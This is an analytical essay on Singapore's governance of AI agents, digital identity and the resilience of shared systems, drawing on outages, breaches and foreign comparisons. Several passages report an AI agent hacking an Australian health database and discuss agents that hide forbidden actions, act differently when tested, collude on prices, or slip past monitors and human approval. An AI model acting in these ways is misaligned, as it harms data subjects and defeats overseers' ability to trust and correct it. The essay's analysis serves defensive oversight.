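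These rules are hard to apply when an agent works for several people. Suppose a human resources manager and a salesperson share an assistant. The assistant can refuse to open a personnel file for the salesperson, but it may still have the file's contents in memory from helping the manager. Agents that create other agents pose a similar problem, because someone has to trace the permissions through each step. IMDA acknowledges that most current login systems assume a single individual with fixed permissions and better standards are still in development.

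### The proposal for a national registry

A company's internal list doesn't help a bank or shop that receives a request from someone else's agent. On 4 November 2026 Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry that would let different parties verify an agent's identity and mandate, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

A registry that records each agent's mandate, meaning what its owner has authorised it to do, is much harder to run than one that lists only agents and their owners. Suppose a woman authorises an agent to spend up to S$800 on a flight before Friday. The airline needs to know that the agent is hers, that the fare is within her limit and that she has not withdrawn the authorisation. If she withdraws it on Wednesday, the registry must show this before the agent tries to pay on Thursday. With the simpler registry, the airline could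 check whose agent it is, but not the spending limit or whether the authorisation still stands.

Jasmin Lau, by then a senior minister of state, replied that the government supported the aims of the proposal. She wanted agents to work across different platforms without creating "walled gardens", a phrase she took from Tin. She did not commit to a national registry, but said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and consider whether such shared infrastructure might eventually be necessary. She also pointed to work by private companies, including Visa and Google, and said China, the United States and Estonia were exploring similar questions.

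Waiting has some advantages, because agents and the standards for identifying them are changing quickly and a national system designed now could soon be out of date. A central registry could also become a single point of failure. But if each large company builds its own system first, shops may have to support several, and the "walled gardens" that Lau wants to avoid could be hard to remove.

IMDA is exploring a less centralised method with Google and the internet companies GoDaddy, Infoblox and Cloudflare. It would use the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use, to identify agents as well. For example, a bank might list its agents under the web address it already controls, so that others could look them up. This would confirm who controls the address, but not whether they are honest. Scammers who can set up a fake Singpass login page could also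 set up an address for a fake bank's agent.

GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that public agencies deploy and the officers responsible for them. This is stricter than IMDA's advice because it names a responsible officer. GovTech is also starting while there are still relatively few agents, which should make them easier to count than the government's cameras have been. AsiaOne does not mention any plan to publish the registry. A public version could leave out sensitive security details and still show which agencies use agents and what for.

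Either kind of registry is mainly useful for agents whose owners want to follow the rules. An agent that breaks into a computer through a security flaw does not need to present its identity. A registry would be more useful if banks and public agencies refused requests from unregistered agents, though they would still need a way to recognise an agent that logs in as its user.

### Checks on agents that handle money

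On 3 July 2026, MAS published a white paper with financial institutions and technology companies, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. Its framework uses checkpoints to verify and record each action an agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. The framework is meant for agents that act too fast for people to supervise in practice, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026).

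Suppose a bank lets an agent move up to S$5 million between the bank's own accounts, and the agent proposes sending S$2 million to an account outside the bank. The amount is within its limit but the destination isn't permitted, so the checkpoint should block the transfer, however good the agent's explanation sounds. Software can check every transfer this way, while human reviewers may have time for only a small share.

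The checkpoint can still approve a bad decision. If the agent moves S$4 million to the wrong bank-owned account, the transfer satisfies both limits, but the bank may then be short of money where it needs it. The records should help staff find out what happened and correct it. According to the international law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the framework covers which records firms keep for review, accountability and putting things right.

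Companies have tested the safeguards in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and client services. The summaries by Xinhua and the law firms do not report how many harmful actions the checkpoints stopped, or how many legitimate ones they delayed. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls the proposal an industry-developed framework. Baker McKenzie adds that it is not regulatory guidance and does not set supervisory expectations. A bank can therefore ignore this design. However, MAS will still expect it to manage the risks of its agents under the general AI guidelines issued in October.

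In a speech on 19 November, *Advancing the Future of Finance*, MAS's managing director discussed safe AI agents as one of two developments reshaping finance (Chia, 2026).

### What the framework leaves out

The agent framework places no duties on the companies that develop the underlying models. IMDA includes these companies in its diagram of the supply chain, but its advice is for the organisations that deploy agents. It says they should ask suppliers how their agents handle data and settle responsibilities in a contract. A large bank can probably get answers, but a shop with ten employees that subscribes to a popular agent will usually have to accept the supplier's terms and may not have the expertise to judge them. If the supplier's controls are inadequate, IMDA suggests that the organisation limit what it uses the agent for. This is sensible, but the supplier can still sell the same product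 to others.

The framework is voluntary, so it sets no penalties and does not require companies to report incidents to a regulator. IMDA does recommend that companies keep logs, set up ways to report failures, and tell users when they are dealing with an agent.

IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may be unreliable, and that agents may appear to collude, for instance when competing companies' pricing agents settle on higher prices. But it does not deal directly with agents that mislead the people overseeing them. It does not discuss, for example, an agent that behaves well only because it has recognised a test, or one that leaves a forbidden action out of its report.

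Some of IMDA's controls would help even if an agent were dishonest. An access limit would still apply, and a log that the agent cannot alter would still show which files it opened. Human approval is more vulnerable because the reviewer often relies on a description the agent wrote. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but two agents that run on the same model may overlook the same problem. A company could test the monitor by having another agent break a rule on purpose.

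### The debate after the Australian breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026) describes this as the first known case of AI hacking a government network. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). At least three members of Singapore's parliament then asked about the risk to Singapore.

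The government's position had already begun to change. In October 2025, Andre Low asked how the government planned to regulate agents, and MDDI (2025) answered that broad laws such as the Personal Data Protection Act covered many AI risks. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 Teo called for several layers of defence, including human oversight and clear limits on AI. Four days later she told Parliament that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

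Teo also said that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agency may not know it has been attacked. In the Australian case, the agent's own developer did not discover until August what had happened in June.

On 7 October Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges". He said that existing rules still apply and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them for more autonomous systems. Agencies are also running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly.

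Teo sounded less sure at an IBM event, where she said the errors and safety issues of agents were "honestly not completely well understood", as quoted by Fintech News Singapore. Both ministers may be right about different risks. A stolen password is a familiar problem even when an agent steals it, but officials have much less experience with several agents producing a result nobody intended.

Alex Yam, another member of parliament, asked whether AI developers had to notify the Singapore authorities promptly of an incident. In AsiaOne's account, Tan Kiat How welcomed companies taking responsibility but did not say that they had to. He said that Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us", and that organisations must protect their own systems. He added that the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules.

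Attackers will not report themselves, but OpenAI, a developer, did eventually report a breach, and a legal deadline might have made it do so sooner. A victim that hears within days can change its passwords and look for missing data. After weeks, the useful logs may be gone. Singapore would have some difficulty enforcing such a deadline against a foreign company, though less if the company sells its products there.

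On 14 October IMDA announced three further measures, which AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes. One is a taskforce on AI-enabled cyberattacks for the telecoms and media sector, which should publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. Another is the guide to testing agents that MDDI had promised in January. Its four steps are identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. The guide draws on work by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which has also tested agents jointly with its counterparts abroad.

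The guide tells testers to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final result. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave the example of an agent handling an online sale that gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. A tester who checked only whether the agent had arranged the sale might have passed the agent.

IMDA also announced the first five accredited testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All except Vulcan are listed as contributors to the agent framework, so they should know the guidance well. A buyer should still ask whether a firm has advised the supplier whose agent it is testing. Ng stressed that accreditation covers specific skills, so the buyer must also check that the firm is accredited to test the kind of agent in question.

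## Failures of shared and central systems

A central system can harm everyone who depends on it if it stops working, if an intruder breaks into it, or if the people who control it give it a wrong or abusive order. Backups are the usual protection against stoppages, but they don't help against a wrong order, because the backup carries it out too. A second copy of a database also gives an intruder another place to steal the data from.

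### The arithmetic of backups

Filing a tax return online requires Singpass, the tax website and a network connection. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all three work at once about 99.7 per cent of the time (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999). Each would be down for about nine hours a year, but online filing would be unavailable for about 26.

A second login route greatly reduces downtime if it fails independently of the first. If each route is down 0.001 of the time, the chance that both are down at once is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which comes to about 32 seconds a year. But the routes may share a common cause of failure, a single fault that disables systems meant to back each other up. If such faults account for a tenth of each route's downtime, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year.

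| Arrangement, with each part up 99.9% of the time | Time without service in a year |
|---|---|
| One component | 8.8 hours |
| Three components, all needed | 26 hours |
| Two login routes, fully independent | 32 seconds |
| Two login routes, a tenth of downtime shared | 53 minutes |

In the last case, adding a third route would save less than half a minute, because the shared faults would disable it too. Halving the shared part would save about 26 minutes. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore usually look for shared faults before buying another backup.

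The figure of 99.9 per cent is realistic. The government requires that level of availability from its cloud providers (Puthucheary, 2023, *Government web services and data hosting (PQ reply by SMS Janil Puthucheary)*). Puthucheary (2022) told Parliament in *Availability of Government digital services (PQ Reply by SMS Janil Puthucheary)* that unscheduled downtime had reduced the availability of government digital services by less than 0.1 per cent in 2021. Services that had any unscheduled downtime were down for a median total of four hours that year. MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on Enhancing Resilience from DDoS Attack* gives availability of at least 99.5 per cent for most critical government systems in 2022, which still allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year.

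These are good averages, but they do not show how many services failed at the same time. If ten hospitals each lose their records for an hour, the average is the same whether this happens on different days or all at once, but on different days an ambulance can go to a hospital that still has its records.

### When Singpass stopped

Singpass and CorpPass, the equivalent login for companies, failed on two consecutive days in February 2018. The first outage, on 8 February, lasted about six hours, according to the website Sureboh. Owen (2018) reports in *Singapore employers disrupted by online government service outages* that the logins slowed almost to a standstill for another four hours the next day. Together, the two failures lasted about ten hours, longer than 99.9 per cent availability would allow in a year. They disrupted hundreds of government services. One human resources manager could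 not file staff retirement contributions for two days and worried that her company would be fined.

GovTech blamed a "server fault" and ruled out a cyberattack. This does not explain why one fault disabled both logins or why the problem returned the next day. GovTech promised a thorough review but does not appear to have published it.

After the outages, Mike Ang, the president of a telecoms industry association, said that a national authentication system "must be fail-safe". The safe response for a login service that breaks down is to refuse everyone, because if Singpass let people in without checking them, a thief could open any account. But refusing everyone harms people who have a deadline to meet. Agencies could prevent much of that harm by automatically extending any deadline that falls during an outage.

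The next well-known failure, on 3 January 2023, was much narrower. The Singpass component that manages a session after someone scans a QR code malfunctioned. GovTech confirmed the disruption at 12.23 p.m. and restored the service at 2.41 p.m., according to Marketing-Interactive's *GovTech says Singpass downtime not linked to traffic surge* (2023). Households could claim S$300 in vouchers from that day by logging in with Singpass. Many users blamed the rush for the disruption, but GovTech's preliminary investigation found no link.

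Passwords and shortcuts inside the app still worked as backups during the fault. But Mothership (2023) reported that the voucher website displayed a message saying Singpass was unavailable and that people should try again later. Backups are of little use to people who do not know about them, and the website could have displayed instructions to log in with a password instead.

Three of Singpass's four login routes now depend on the user's phone, through the app, a passkey or a text-message code. On 16 March 2026 a mechanical fault at the phone company Singtel disrupted mobile service for more than 600,000 users in an outage that lasted about nine hours, according to The Online Citizen's *No evidence of cyberattacks in Singtel outages as authorities probe March disruptions* (2026). A customer with no mobile service could not have received a text code, though the app might have worked over Wi-Fi.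 Someone whose phone is broken or stolen loses nearly every route at once, however reliable GovTech's own computers are.

### Two banks in one building

On 14 October 2023, a contractor's mistake closed valves in the cooling system of a data centre managed by Equinix, according to *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*, an article by two lecturers at Nanyang Technological University. Computers housed there for both DBS and Citibank overheated and shut down.

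Each bank had a backup data centre elsewhere, but neither could fully switch to it because DBS had misconfigured its network and Citibank had connection problems. Services did not fully recover until early the next morning. By then, up to 810,000 attempts to reach the two banks' digital services had failed, and customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions, according to Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023), which reprints the central bank's answer to Parliament.

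The same cooling fault affected both banks, but the problems at their backup sites were separate mistakes that yearly tests at both banks had not revealed. A more demanding test would serve real customers from the backup site for a day. Banks can also copy every transaction to the backup as it happens, but the NTU article points out that this could make customers wait longer for each payment.

MAS requires banks to be able to restore critical systems within four hours, and allows each such system no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. It had already made DBS hold about S$1.6 billion in extra capital because of earlier outages. After this one, it barred the bank for six months from new business ventures and non-essential IT changes. It also stopped DBS from closing branches or removing cash machines until it was satisfied with the repairs. That was sensible, because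 branches with staff and cash can help customers when the app fails. DBS had reopened its branches for four hours on the evening of the outage.

MAS does not supervise the companies that run data centres and expects each bank to check its own supplier. But even a bank that inspects its supplier carefully may not know which of its competitors use the same building. Louis Chua, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether the government monitored how far banks depended on the same data centres. The government did not answer directly, but said it was studying how to make important data centres more resilient.

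### The hospital outages

Singapore's public hospitals and clinics are divided into three clusters. One company, Synapxe, formerly Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), runs IT for all of them. Its outages are the clearest examples of common-cause failures.

The public healthcare clusters' data centres use groups of firewalls, devices that filter network traffic. If one fails, the others are meant to take over. Two devices failed on 25 and 26 August 2022, and the others took over as intended, according to the Ministry of Health's *Network Hardware Issues Affecting the IT systems of Public Healthcare Institutions* (2022). The next day, engineers tried to restore the failed devices using a procedure that had worked before, and the whole group malfunctioned. The fault affected 26 applications, including patient records and pharmacy systems, at 17 institutions and all the public polyclinics.

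On 5 September two more devices failed simultaneously. They were the same Cisco model, and Cisco had traced the August failures to bugs in the devices' built-in software. Identical devices can all contain the same bug, so a spare of the same model gives less protection than it appears to. On 29 September a software error in the firewall of a backup data centre caused a third outage, according to the Leader of the Opposition's *REVIEW OF CAUSE FOR DISRUPTION TO ELECTRONIC MEDICAL SYSTEM* (2022), which reprints the health minister's reply.

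Hospitals could buy firewalls from two manufacturers. Engineers would then have to learn two systems and keep their settings consistent, which would create new chances for mistakes. The extra work is easiest to justify where a failure would stop every hospital.

On 13 October 2026 a nine-and-a-half-hour disruption hit all three clusters and affected about 4,000 outpatient appointments. According to AsiaOne's *'We apologise'* (2026), it began with the domain name system, which computers use to find one another. The clusters' shared service needed a security update before a scheduled global change, but the contractor Synapxe had hired to manage the update did not carry it out. Tan Kiat How, senior minister of state for health, called this "a known change and a preventable lapse".

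The hospitals' systems had two data centres, but both relied on the same service and security settings, so switching from one to the other would not have helped. Effectively every fault of this kind would have affected both centres, and a calculation that treated them as independent would have been badly wrong.

Staff booked patients and dispensed medicines by slower methods, and doctors could still read selected patient records but not change them. CNA's *Business as usual for most patients as public healthcare clusters recover* (2026) found that most patients at seven institutions had few or no problems. Tan said there were no known patient safety incidents. But the outage affected mindline 1711, the national mental health helpline, according to AsiaOne's *Healthcare institutions under NHG Health, NUHS and SingHealth hit by digital disruptions* (2026). Hospital incident reports may not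 include people who called the helpline and could not get through.

Tan said that Synapxe remained accountable even though it had outsourced the work. The health ministry will verify the repairs, and a panel of experts from organisations with similar engineering is reviewing the investigation. The panel could ask for a list of everything the two data centres share, including contractors, administrator accounts and software updates. Synapxe could then cut off each one during a drill to see what stops working.

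Manual work was an adequate fallback in October because staff still knew how to do it. The Straits Times opinion article *Two tech outages in a month are a warning for Singapore's hospitals* (2026) argues that hospitals will need more than manual fallbacks as they rely more on clinical AI. A nurse who has spent three years confirming a computer's ranking of emergency patients may be slow to rank 40 of them without the computer.

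### Why Singpass survived the Microsoft outage

A month later, on 13 November 2026, a worldwide Microsoft outage disrupted e-mail at Singapore's government agencies, courts and major banks. Singpass and the emergency phone lines kept working (Wong, 2026, *Some S’pore govt systems affected by Microsoft outage; no impact on Singpass*). Online court filing and core banking services also continued. The tax authority directed people to its live chat and the message service on its website.

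GovTech did not say why, but the most likely explanation is that none of Singpass's login routes needs e-mail. Keeping the login separate from office software was a good choice, because people who could not e-mail the tax authority could still log in to its website. But the outage did not test Singpass's own backups, because nothing that Singpass depended on seems to have failed.

### Break-ins at SingHealth and in schools

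Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, an intruder copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from the database of SingHealth, one of the three clusters. The intruder also took records of the medicines dispensed to 160,000 outpatients (Lim, 2019, *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated*), and specifically and repeatedly targeted Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's records.

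The government appointed a committee of inquiry, which heard 37 witnesses over 22 days and published most of its report. MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) summarises the findings. The committee concluded that the attacker was skilled and of a kind that states typically support, but that the theft was not inevitable. It found that IHiS could have fixed many of the technical weaknesses beforehand. Some IHiS administrators noticed suspicious activity and followed it up, but certain staff responsible for handling incidents failed to act in time even when the signs were clear.

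SingHealth was legally responsible for the database but lacked the expertise to judge its security. The committee found SingHealth "wholly dependent" on IHiS, even at management level. A hidden drawback of putting all the skilled people in one organisation is that its customers may lose the ability to tell whether it is doing a good job. Each cluster would need at least a few security engineers of its own to question the central provider.

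The committee made 16 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The PDPC fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000, its largest penalties up to then. The government paused the launch of its new systems for two weeks while it checked existing ones, and found that the same attacker had not breached them. Separate databases had limited the theft to one cluster's patients, whereas the 2026 outage of the shared name service disrupted all three clusters. However, the outage ended the same day, while the exposure of the stolen records cannot be reversed.

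Teo (2024), in *Breaches of Singpass and Steps to Enhance Its Security*, reported no detected breach of Singpass itself in the previous five years, although criminals stole or bought many individual accounts. An undetected breach is still possible, since the inquiry into SingHealth found that the attacker there went unnoticed for a long time.

An intruder who can send commands to a system may do more damage than one who can only read its data. Singapore's schools used the Mobile Guardian app to block websites and limit screen time on students' tablets and laptops. The app failed three times in 2024, according to the Ministry of Education's *Mobile Guardian Device Management Application* (2024).

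In April an attacker exploited poor password practices at the company to get into a portal containing personal data about parents and staff. That portal could not be used to change anything on the devices. In late July an engineer at the company entered a wrong expiry date, and some students' devices lost their internet connection or stopped working. On 4 August an attacker used the system to wipe customers' devices around the world, including about 13,000 in Singapore, or 8 per cent of those used by secondary students. The ministry first reported that 26 schools were affected (*Mobile Guardian Device Management Application to be Removed from Personal Learning Devices*, 2024).

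About one in six of the wiped devices lost some data. Fewer than 5 per cent of students could not recover all their work, because they had no backup. The ministry sent more than 300 extra engineers and staff to schools, and some schools postponed tests.

The ministry and the company had responded to earlier warnings. After the April breach, the ministry demanded an outside investigation and the company strengthened its security. On 30 May, a member of the public reported a possible weakness. Ministry staff could not reproduce it the next morning because the company had just updated the software, and in June an independent tester confirmed that the update had fixed it. The same tester found new weaknesses, which the company had not finished fixing by the end of July. Investigators later found another weakness that could have allowed the August attack. Each test was reasonable, but the tests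 did not make it safe for one company to be able to wipe so many devices at once.

Schools need to wipe a tablet when someone steals it, but they almost never need to wipe thousands in one night. A limit of 20 wipes an hour across all schools would have kept the damage from a ten-hour attack to 200 devices. The limit would have to be somewhere the intruder could not change it, such as in software run by the tablets' manufacturer, because someone who controls the management server could remove a limit stored on it.

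### Wrong orders from the right people

Authorised staff, including the engineer who entered the wrong expiry date and those who tried to repair the hospital firewalls, unintentionally caused several of the failures above. On 31 March 2023, the immigration system at Singapore's land and air checkpoints was disrupted for about five hours after a scheduled upgrade overloaded it, according to a member's question in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Questions on the Immigration Clearance System Disruption*.

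Making each change in one place first, and waiting before making it elsewhere, would help more than stricter logins, which would not have prevented any of these mistakes. If engineers had upgraded one checkpoint before the rest, an overload might have delayed travellers only there. This is slower, and it doesn't catch every mistake. A wrong expiry date does no harm until the date arrives, and then it affects every device that has it.

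A system can also work correctly while carrying out a wrong instruction. ACRA's portal worked as instructed when it showed full NRIC numbers, and the police could legally demand TraceTogether data despite a minister's promise. Neither case proves deliberate abuse. But a technical barrier cannot screen out abusive orders from someone authorised to give orders. Guarding against them requires a second person who can refuse, a record that the first person cannot erase, and someone outside the organisation who reads that record.

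### South Korea and Estonia

South Korea's government learned the danger of relying on one building when a fire broke out on 26 September 2025 at its National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre for central government. The fire started while workers were moving batteries. Officials first counted 647 systems out of service and later raised the figure to 709. The fire directly damaged 96 of them. It also destroyed G-Drive, an online store that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' files and had no backup outside the building. Many services took weeks to return.

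Heat, smoke and a power cut affected all of those systems, even though they ran different software for different ministries and a bug in one would not necessarily have affected the rest. As with DBS and Citibank, a diagram of the software would not have shown what the systems had in common.

Estonia distributes its data more widely. Each agency keeps its own database, so a fire at the land registry would stop land queries but leave the population register running. Since 2001 agencies have exchanged information through X-Road, which lets one agency's server query another's directly. The servers encrypt, sign and log each exchange. X-Road still has some shared parts, including a central list of approved members. Estonia also keeps copies of essential registers in a data centre in Luxembourg.

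This design did not protect Estonia from a flaw in the identity card that people used to log in. In 2017 researchers found that the card's chip, made by the German company Infineon, generated weak cryptographic keys. Someone with enough computing power could work out a card's secret key from its public one and impersonate the holder. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

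The government learned of the problem at the end of August and suspended the affected cards' certificates in early November. Holders replaced the certificates online or at an office. Officials knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw. People could also log in with Mobile-ID, which stored its keys on a phone's SIM card and did not use the faulty chip.

A fire like the one in Daejeon would probably have done less damage to Estonia's distributed databases than it did to South Korea's systems. But distributing the databases did not protect Estonia from the card flaw, because every agency accepted the same card. Estonia managed that problem with a second kind of login and a central authority that could suspend the card login. A country that copies X-Road would still need both.

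### The case for centralising

Skilled engineers are scarce, and on a central team each engineer's work can benefit every agency. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in login software. If one central team repairs it in two days, 50 agencies are exposed for a total of 100 agency-days. If each agency runs its own login and takes an average of 30 days to repair it, the total is 1,500. Separate logins also give an attacker far more chances to find an agency that has forgotten to make the repair.

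Central systems can also be more reliable on ordinary days. If 50 separate logins are each down for 20 hours a year and a shared one is down for nine hours, people lose less than half as much time with the shared one. Puthucheary made a similar argument for commercial cloud services, which he partly credited for the low downtime in 2021.

A central operator can also shut off a dangerous system quickly. Mobile Guardian stopped the attack by turning off its servers, and the education ministry started removing the app from every device the next day. If each school had chosen its own software, an attack on one product would have reached fewer devices, but the ministry might have needed days to find out which schools used that product.

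These are strong arguments for sharing the work of building, watching and repairing systems, but weaker ones for giving every system the same power supply, name service or administrator account. Concentrating good engineers at Synapxe did not cause the October outage. A central team can run two separate services, although it must then avoid joining them again to save money.

Whether that money is well spent depends on how harm grows with the size of an outage. If 50 agencies stop issuing licences for a day, the harm is probably about 50 times what it would be for one. If every hospital loses its records at once, the harm is likely to grow faster than the number of hospitals affected, because patients have nowhere else to go. Services like hospital records are the best candidates for a separate backup, even if it costs more in an average year.

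### If a national agent registry failed

Tin Pei Ling's proposed registry would let a bank or shop confirm whose AI agent it is dealing with and what the owner has authorised. Singapore has not built one, so it can still decide what should happen when a registry fails.

Suppose 100,000 agents each need a registry check every ten minutes, or 600,000 checks an hour in total. If the registry stopped for nine and a half hours, as the hospital systems did, 5.7 million checks would fail. Refusing by default, as IMDA recommends when an approval process fails, would halt every agent. A delayed restaurant booking would do little harm, but if an agent that reorders medicine for a clinic halted, staff might no longer know how to do its work.

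Allowing requests by default would keep the agents working but remove the check. If one request in 1,000 is normally unauthorised, about 5,700 unauthorised requests would go through during the outage. The number would probably be higher, because attackers would notice the outage. They could also cause one themselves. On 1 November 2023, a flood of abnormal traffic got around the service meant to block it and cut off internet access at all three of Singapore's public health clusters for seven hours, Mothership (2023) reported. If a registry allowed every request when overloaded, an attacker could flood it to switch off the check and then empty accounts.

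Signed permissions would avoid the worst of both choices. The registry could give each agent a digital permission that a bank can verify without contacting the registry. If permissions last 12 hours and agents renew them every hour, each agent has at least 11 hours left when the registry stops, which is enough for an outage like October's.

The disadvantage is that a stolen agent might keep working for up to 12 hours after its owner reports it. If permissions lasted only five minutes, the owner could stop it almost at once, but even a short outage would stop everyone's agents. The right length therefore depends on the action. An agent could use a 12-hour permission to read a bus timetable but need a new one to transfer S$10,000. During an outage it would then lose its most dangerous powers first, as in October, when hospital staff could read some records but not change them.

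The registry would also depend on other systems. If owners authorise their agents through Singpass, and the agents run on a cloud service, a new authorisation needs the registry, Singpass and the cloud service all to be working. If each is available 99.9 per cent of the time, owners would again be unable to authorise anything for about 26 hours a year. IMDA is exploring a way to identify agents through the domain name system, which would spread the records among many owners. But the hospital outage began in a domain name service, so banks would still have to check whether they all rely on the same domain name service.

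A break-in would be worse than an outage. An intruder who stole the registry's signing key could create valid permissions for any agent, and a backup registry using the same key would accept them too. Banks should therefore keep their own payment limits, even for agents with valid credentials. The registry should also be able to replace its key quickly, and Estonia's experience suggests that officials should rehearse doing so before they need to.

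The power to stop agents creates a different danger. An official who means to suspend one faulty version of a company's agent might suspend every agent the company has made, and hospitals, shops and banks could lose their agents within minutes. Requiring three signatures would prevent many such mistakes but slow the response to a real attack. A compromise is to let one duty officer stop a group of agents immediately, with the order expiring after six hours unless a second, independent official confirms it. Orders that give agents more power can wait for both signatures, since delaying them rarely endangers anyone.

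The registry would be most useful in an emergency if it also recorded which model each agent runs on. Two agents from different companies may share a model and fail in the same way, as the two identical firewalls did. If a model proved faulty, officials could use the record to warn everyone who depends on it, just as Estonia could identify which cards had the weak chip. An intruder could use the same record to choose which agents to attack with a newly discovered flaw, so the registry should let each bank or hospital see only the entries for the agents it deals with.

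## What depends on Singapore's size, politics and public trust

Another government could copy most of Singapore's practices and still get different results. Singapore is a small country with one tier of government, the same party has held office since 1959, and most residents tell pollsters that they trust the government. These conditions make it much easier to connect one login to 1,400 services, but a bank does not need them to cap an AI agent's daily payments.

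### Model, exception or warning

Some people see Singapore as a working model. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said in Jakarta in June 2026 that Singapore would invest in governance toolkits and language models for the whole region (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). In Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, Kristina Fong of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute calls the Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify "prime examples" of data protection authorities shaping policy. The best argument for treating Singapore as a model is that many of the practices don't depend on a particular kind of politics. Any transport authority, for example, can publish incidents in which nobody was hurt. Singapore has already worked out the procedures, so others can start from them.

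Another view is that the procedures work because of who carries them out. Fong herself warns that data protection authorities in Southeast Asia differ widely in ability and that some would need more staff and money before they could supervise AI. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) attributes the uneven use of AI guidance from ASEAN, the association of 11 Southeast Asian countries, to similar gaps. The Centre for Liveable Cities' official history also supports this view, as it credits coordinated planning for the country's gains. A ministry that has its own engineers and serves a government that expects to win the next election can attempt projects that would be too risky elsewhere.

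Critics see Singapore's record as a warning. The digital-rights lawyer Adam Schwartz has raised fears about smart lampposts, and opposition member He Ting Ru has questioned who checks ministers. Outsiders would have trouble finding proof of abuse, so the critics' argument does not depend on it. The government does not count its enforcement cameras, and the police can demand data without a judge's approval. A country that copied the cameras first and planned to add the checks later might never add them, since by then its agencies would rely on the data and resist limits.

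These views can all be right because they concern different things. Singapore's procedures are worth copying, but its speed is hard to match, and its lack of outside supervision is a reason not to adopt everything it does. How far each point applies to another country depends on which of Singapore's conditions that country shares.

### One tier of government and the Toronto comparison

The Land Transport Authority did not need a town council's permission to run driverless shuttles in Punggol. In many countries a city owns the pavements, a province makes the privacy rules and a national government regulates telecoms, so a sensor network needs approval from all three. If each government independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all three will agree about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

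Singapore avoids those disputes, but it also has no second government with its own lawyers and auditors to object to a bad plan. The Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments were all involved in Quayside, a five-hectare site on Toronto's waterfront. In October 2017, Waterfront Toronto, a public corporation the three had set up together, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan the district. Sidewalk proposed timber buildings, heated pavements and sensors to measure things like traffic and energy use.

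Opposition grew over the next two years. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as Sidewalk's adviser in October 2018 because the company would not guarantee that everyone collecting data there would remove identifying details at the source. In April 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued Waterfront Toronto and all three governments. Sidewalk then published a plan that extended far beyond the original site. It also proposed an "urban data trust", an independent body that would approve data collection. In October 2019 Waterfront Toronto held the company to the original site and made it drop the trust and rely on existing and future public law.

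Sidewalk cancelled the Toronto project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty during the pandemic. Its opponents therefore cannot take full credit for ending it, but they had won concessions on land and data before money became a problem. Singapore's critics cannot claim to have stopped the lamppost trial, which the government ended without saying whether it would have accepted facial recognition.

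This scrutiny left Toronto with no new district after two and a half years of planning. In 2022, Waterfront Toronto chose other developers for a plan centred on housing and green space. The comparison with Singapore is imperfect because Quayside's planner was a foreign company whose sister business sells advertising, while Singapore's government ran the lamppost project itself. Some Torontonians who opposed Sidewalk might have accepted the same sensors from their city council.

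### A small country

Singapore has had only 19 firms in its financial sandbox in nine years and has approved only 30 autonomous vehicles, so its officials can know every operator. They can phone a chief executive after an incident, and a firm that misleads them will have to deal with the same officials again.

A larger country can only partly reproduce this by hiring more officials. Suppose one official can follow 20 firms closely. Ten officials can cover 200 firms and meet to share what they learn, but 10,000 firms would need 500 officials, who could not all know what the others had learned. They would need written standards and a shared database of incidents. A large country could instead start with one city or industry, but it would still have to write those standards before expanding.

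Small size has drawbacks too. A regulator may be reluctant to punish firms whose help it needs for the next pilot. Independent experts are also scarce. Most of the testing firms that IMDA first accredited had contributed to its framework for agents, which leaves fewer people to point out any gaps in it.

### One party in office since 1959

Smart Nation is 12 years old and has continued under a second prime minister from the same party. The central bank could give banks until October 2028 to meet the last of its AI guidelines with little fear that a new government would scrap them. Political continuity helps with work that brings no quick reward, such as replacing old databases. Companies are also more willing to invest in meeting a rule they expect to last.

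A new governing party has a motive to look for its predecessor's mistakes, but Singapore has never had a change of governing party. In Ontario, for example, a new party took power in June 2018, a few months after Waterfront Toronto had chosen Sidewalk Labs. That December, the province's auditor general reported that Sidewalk had received more information than its rivals before the competition began. The new government then dismissed three of the directors the province had appointed to Waterfront Toronto's board.

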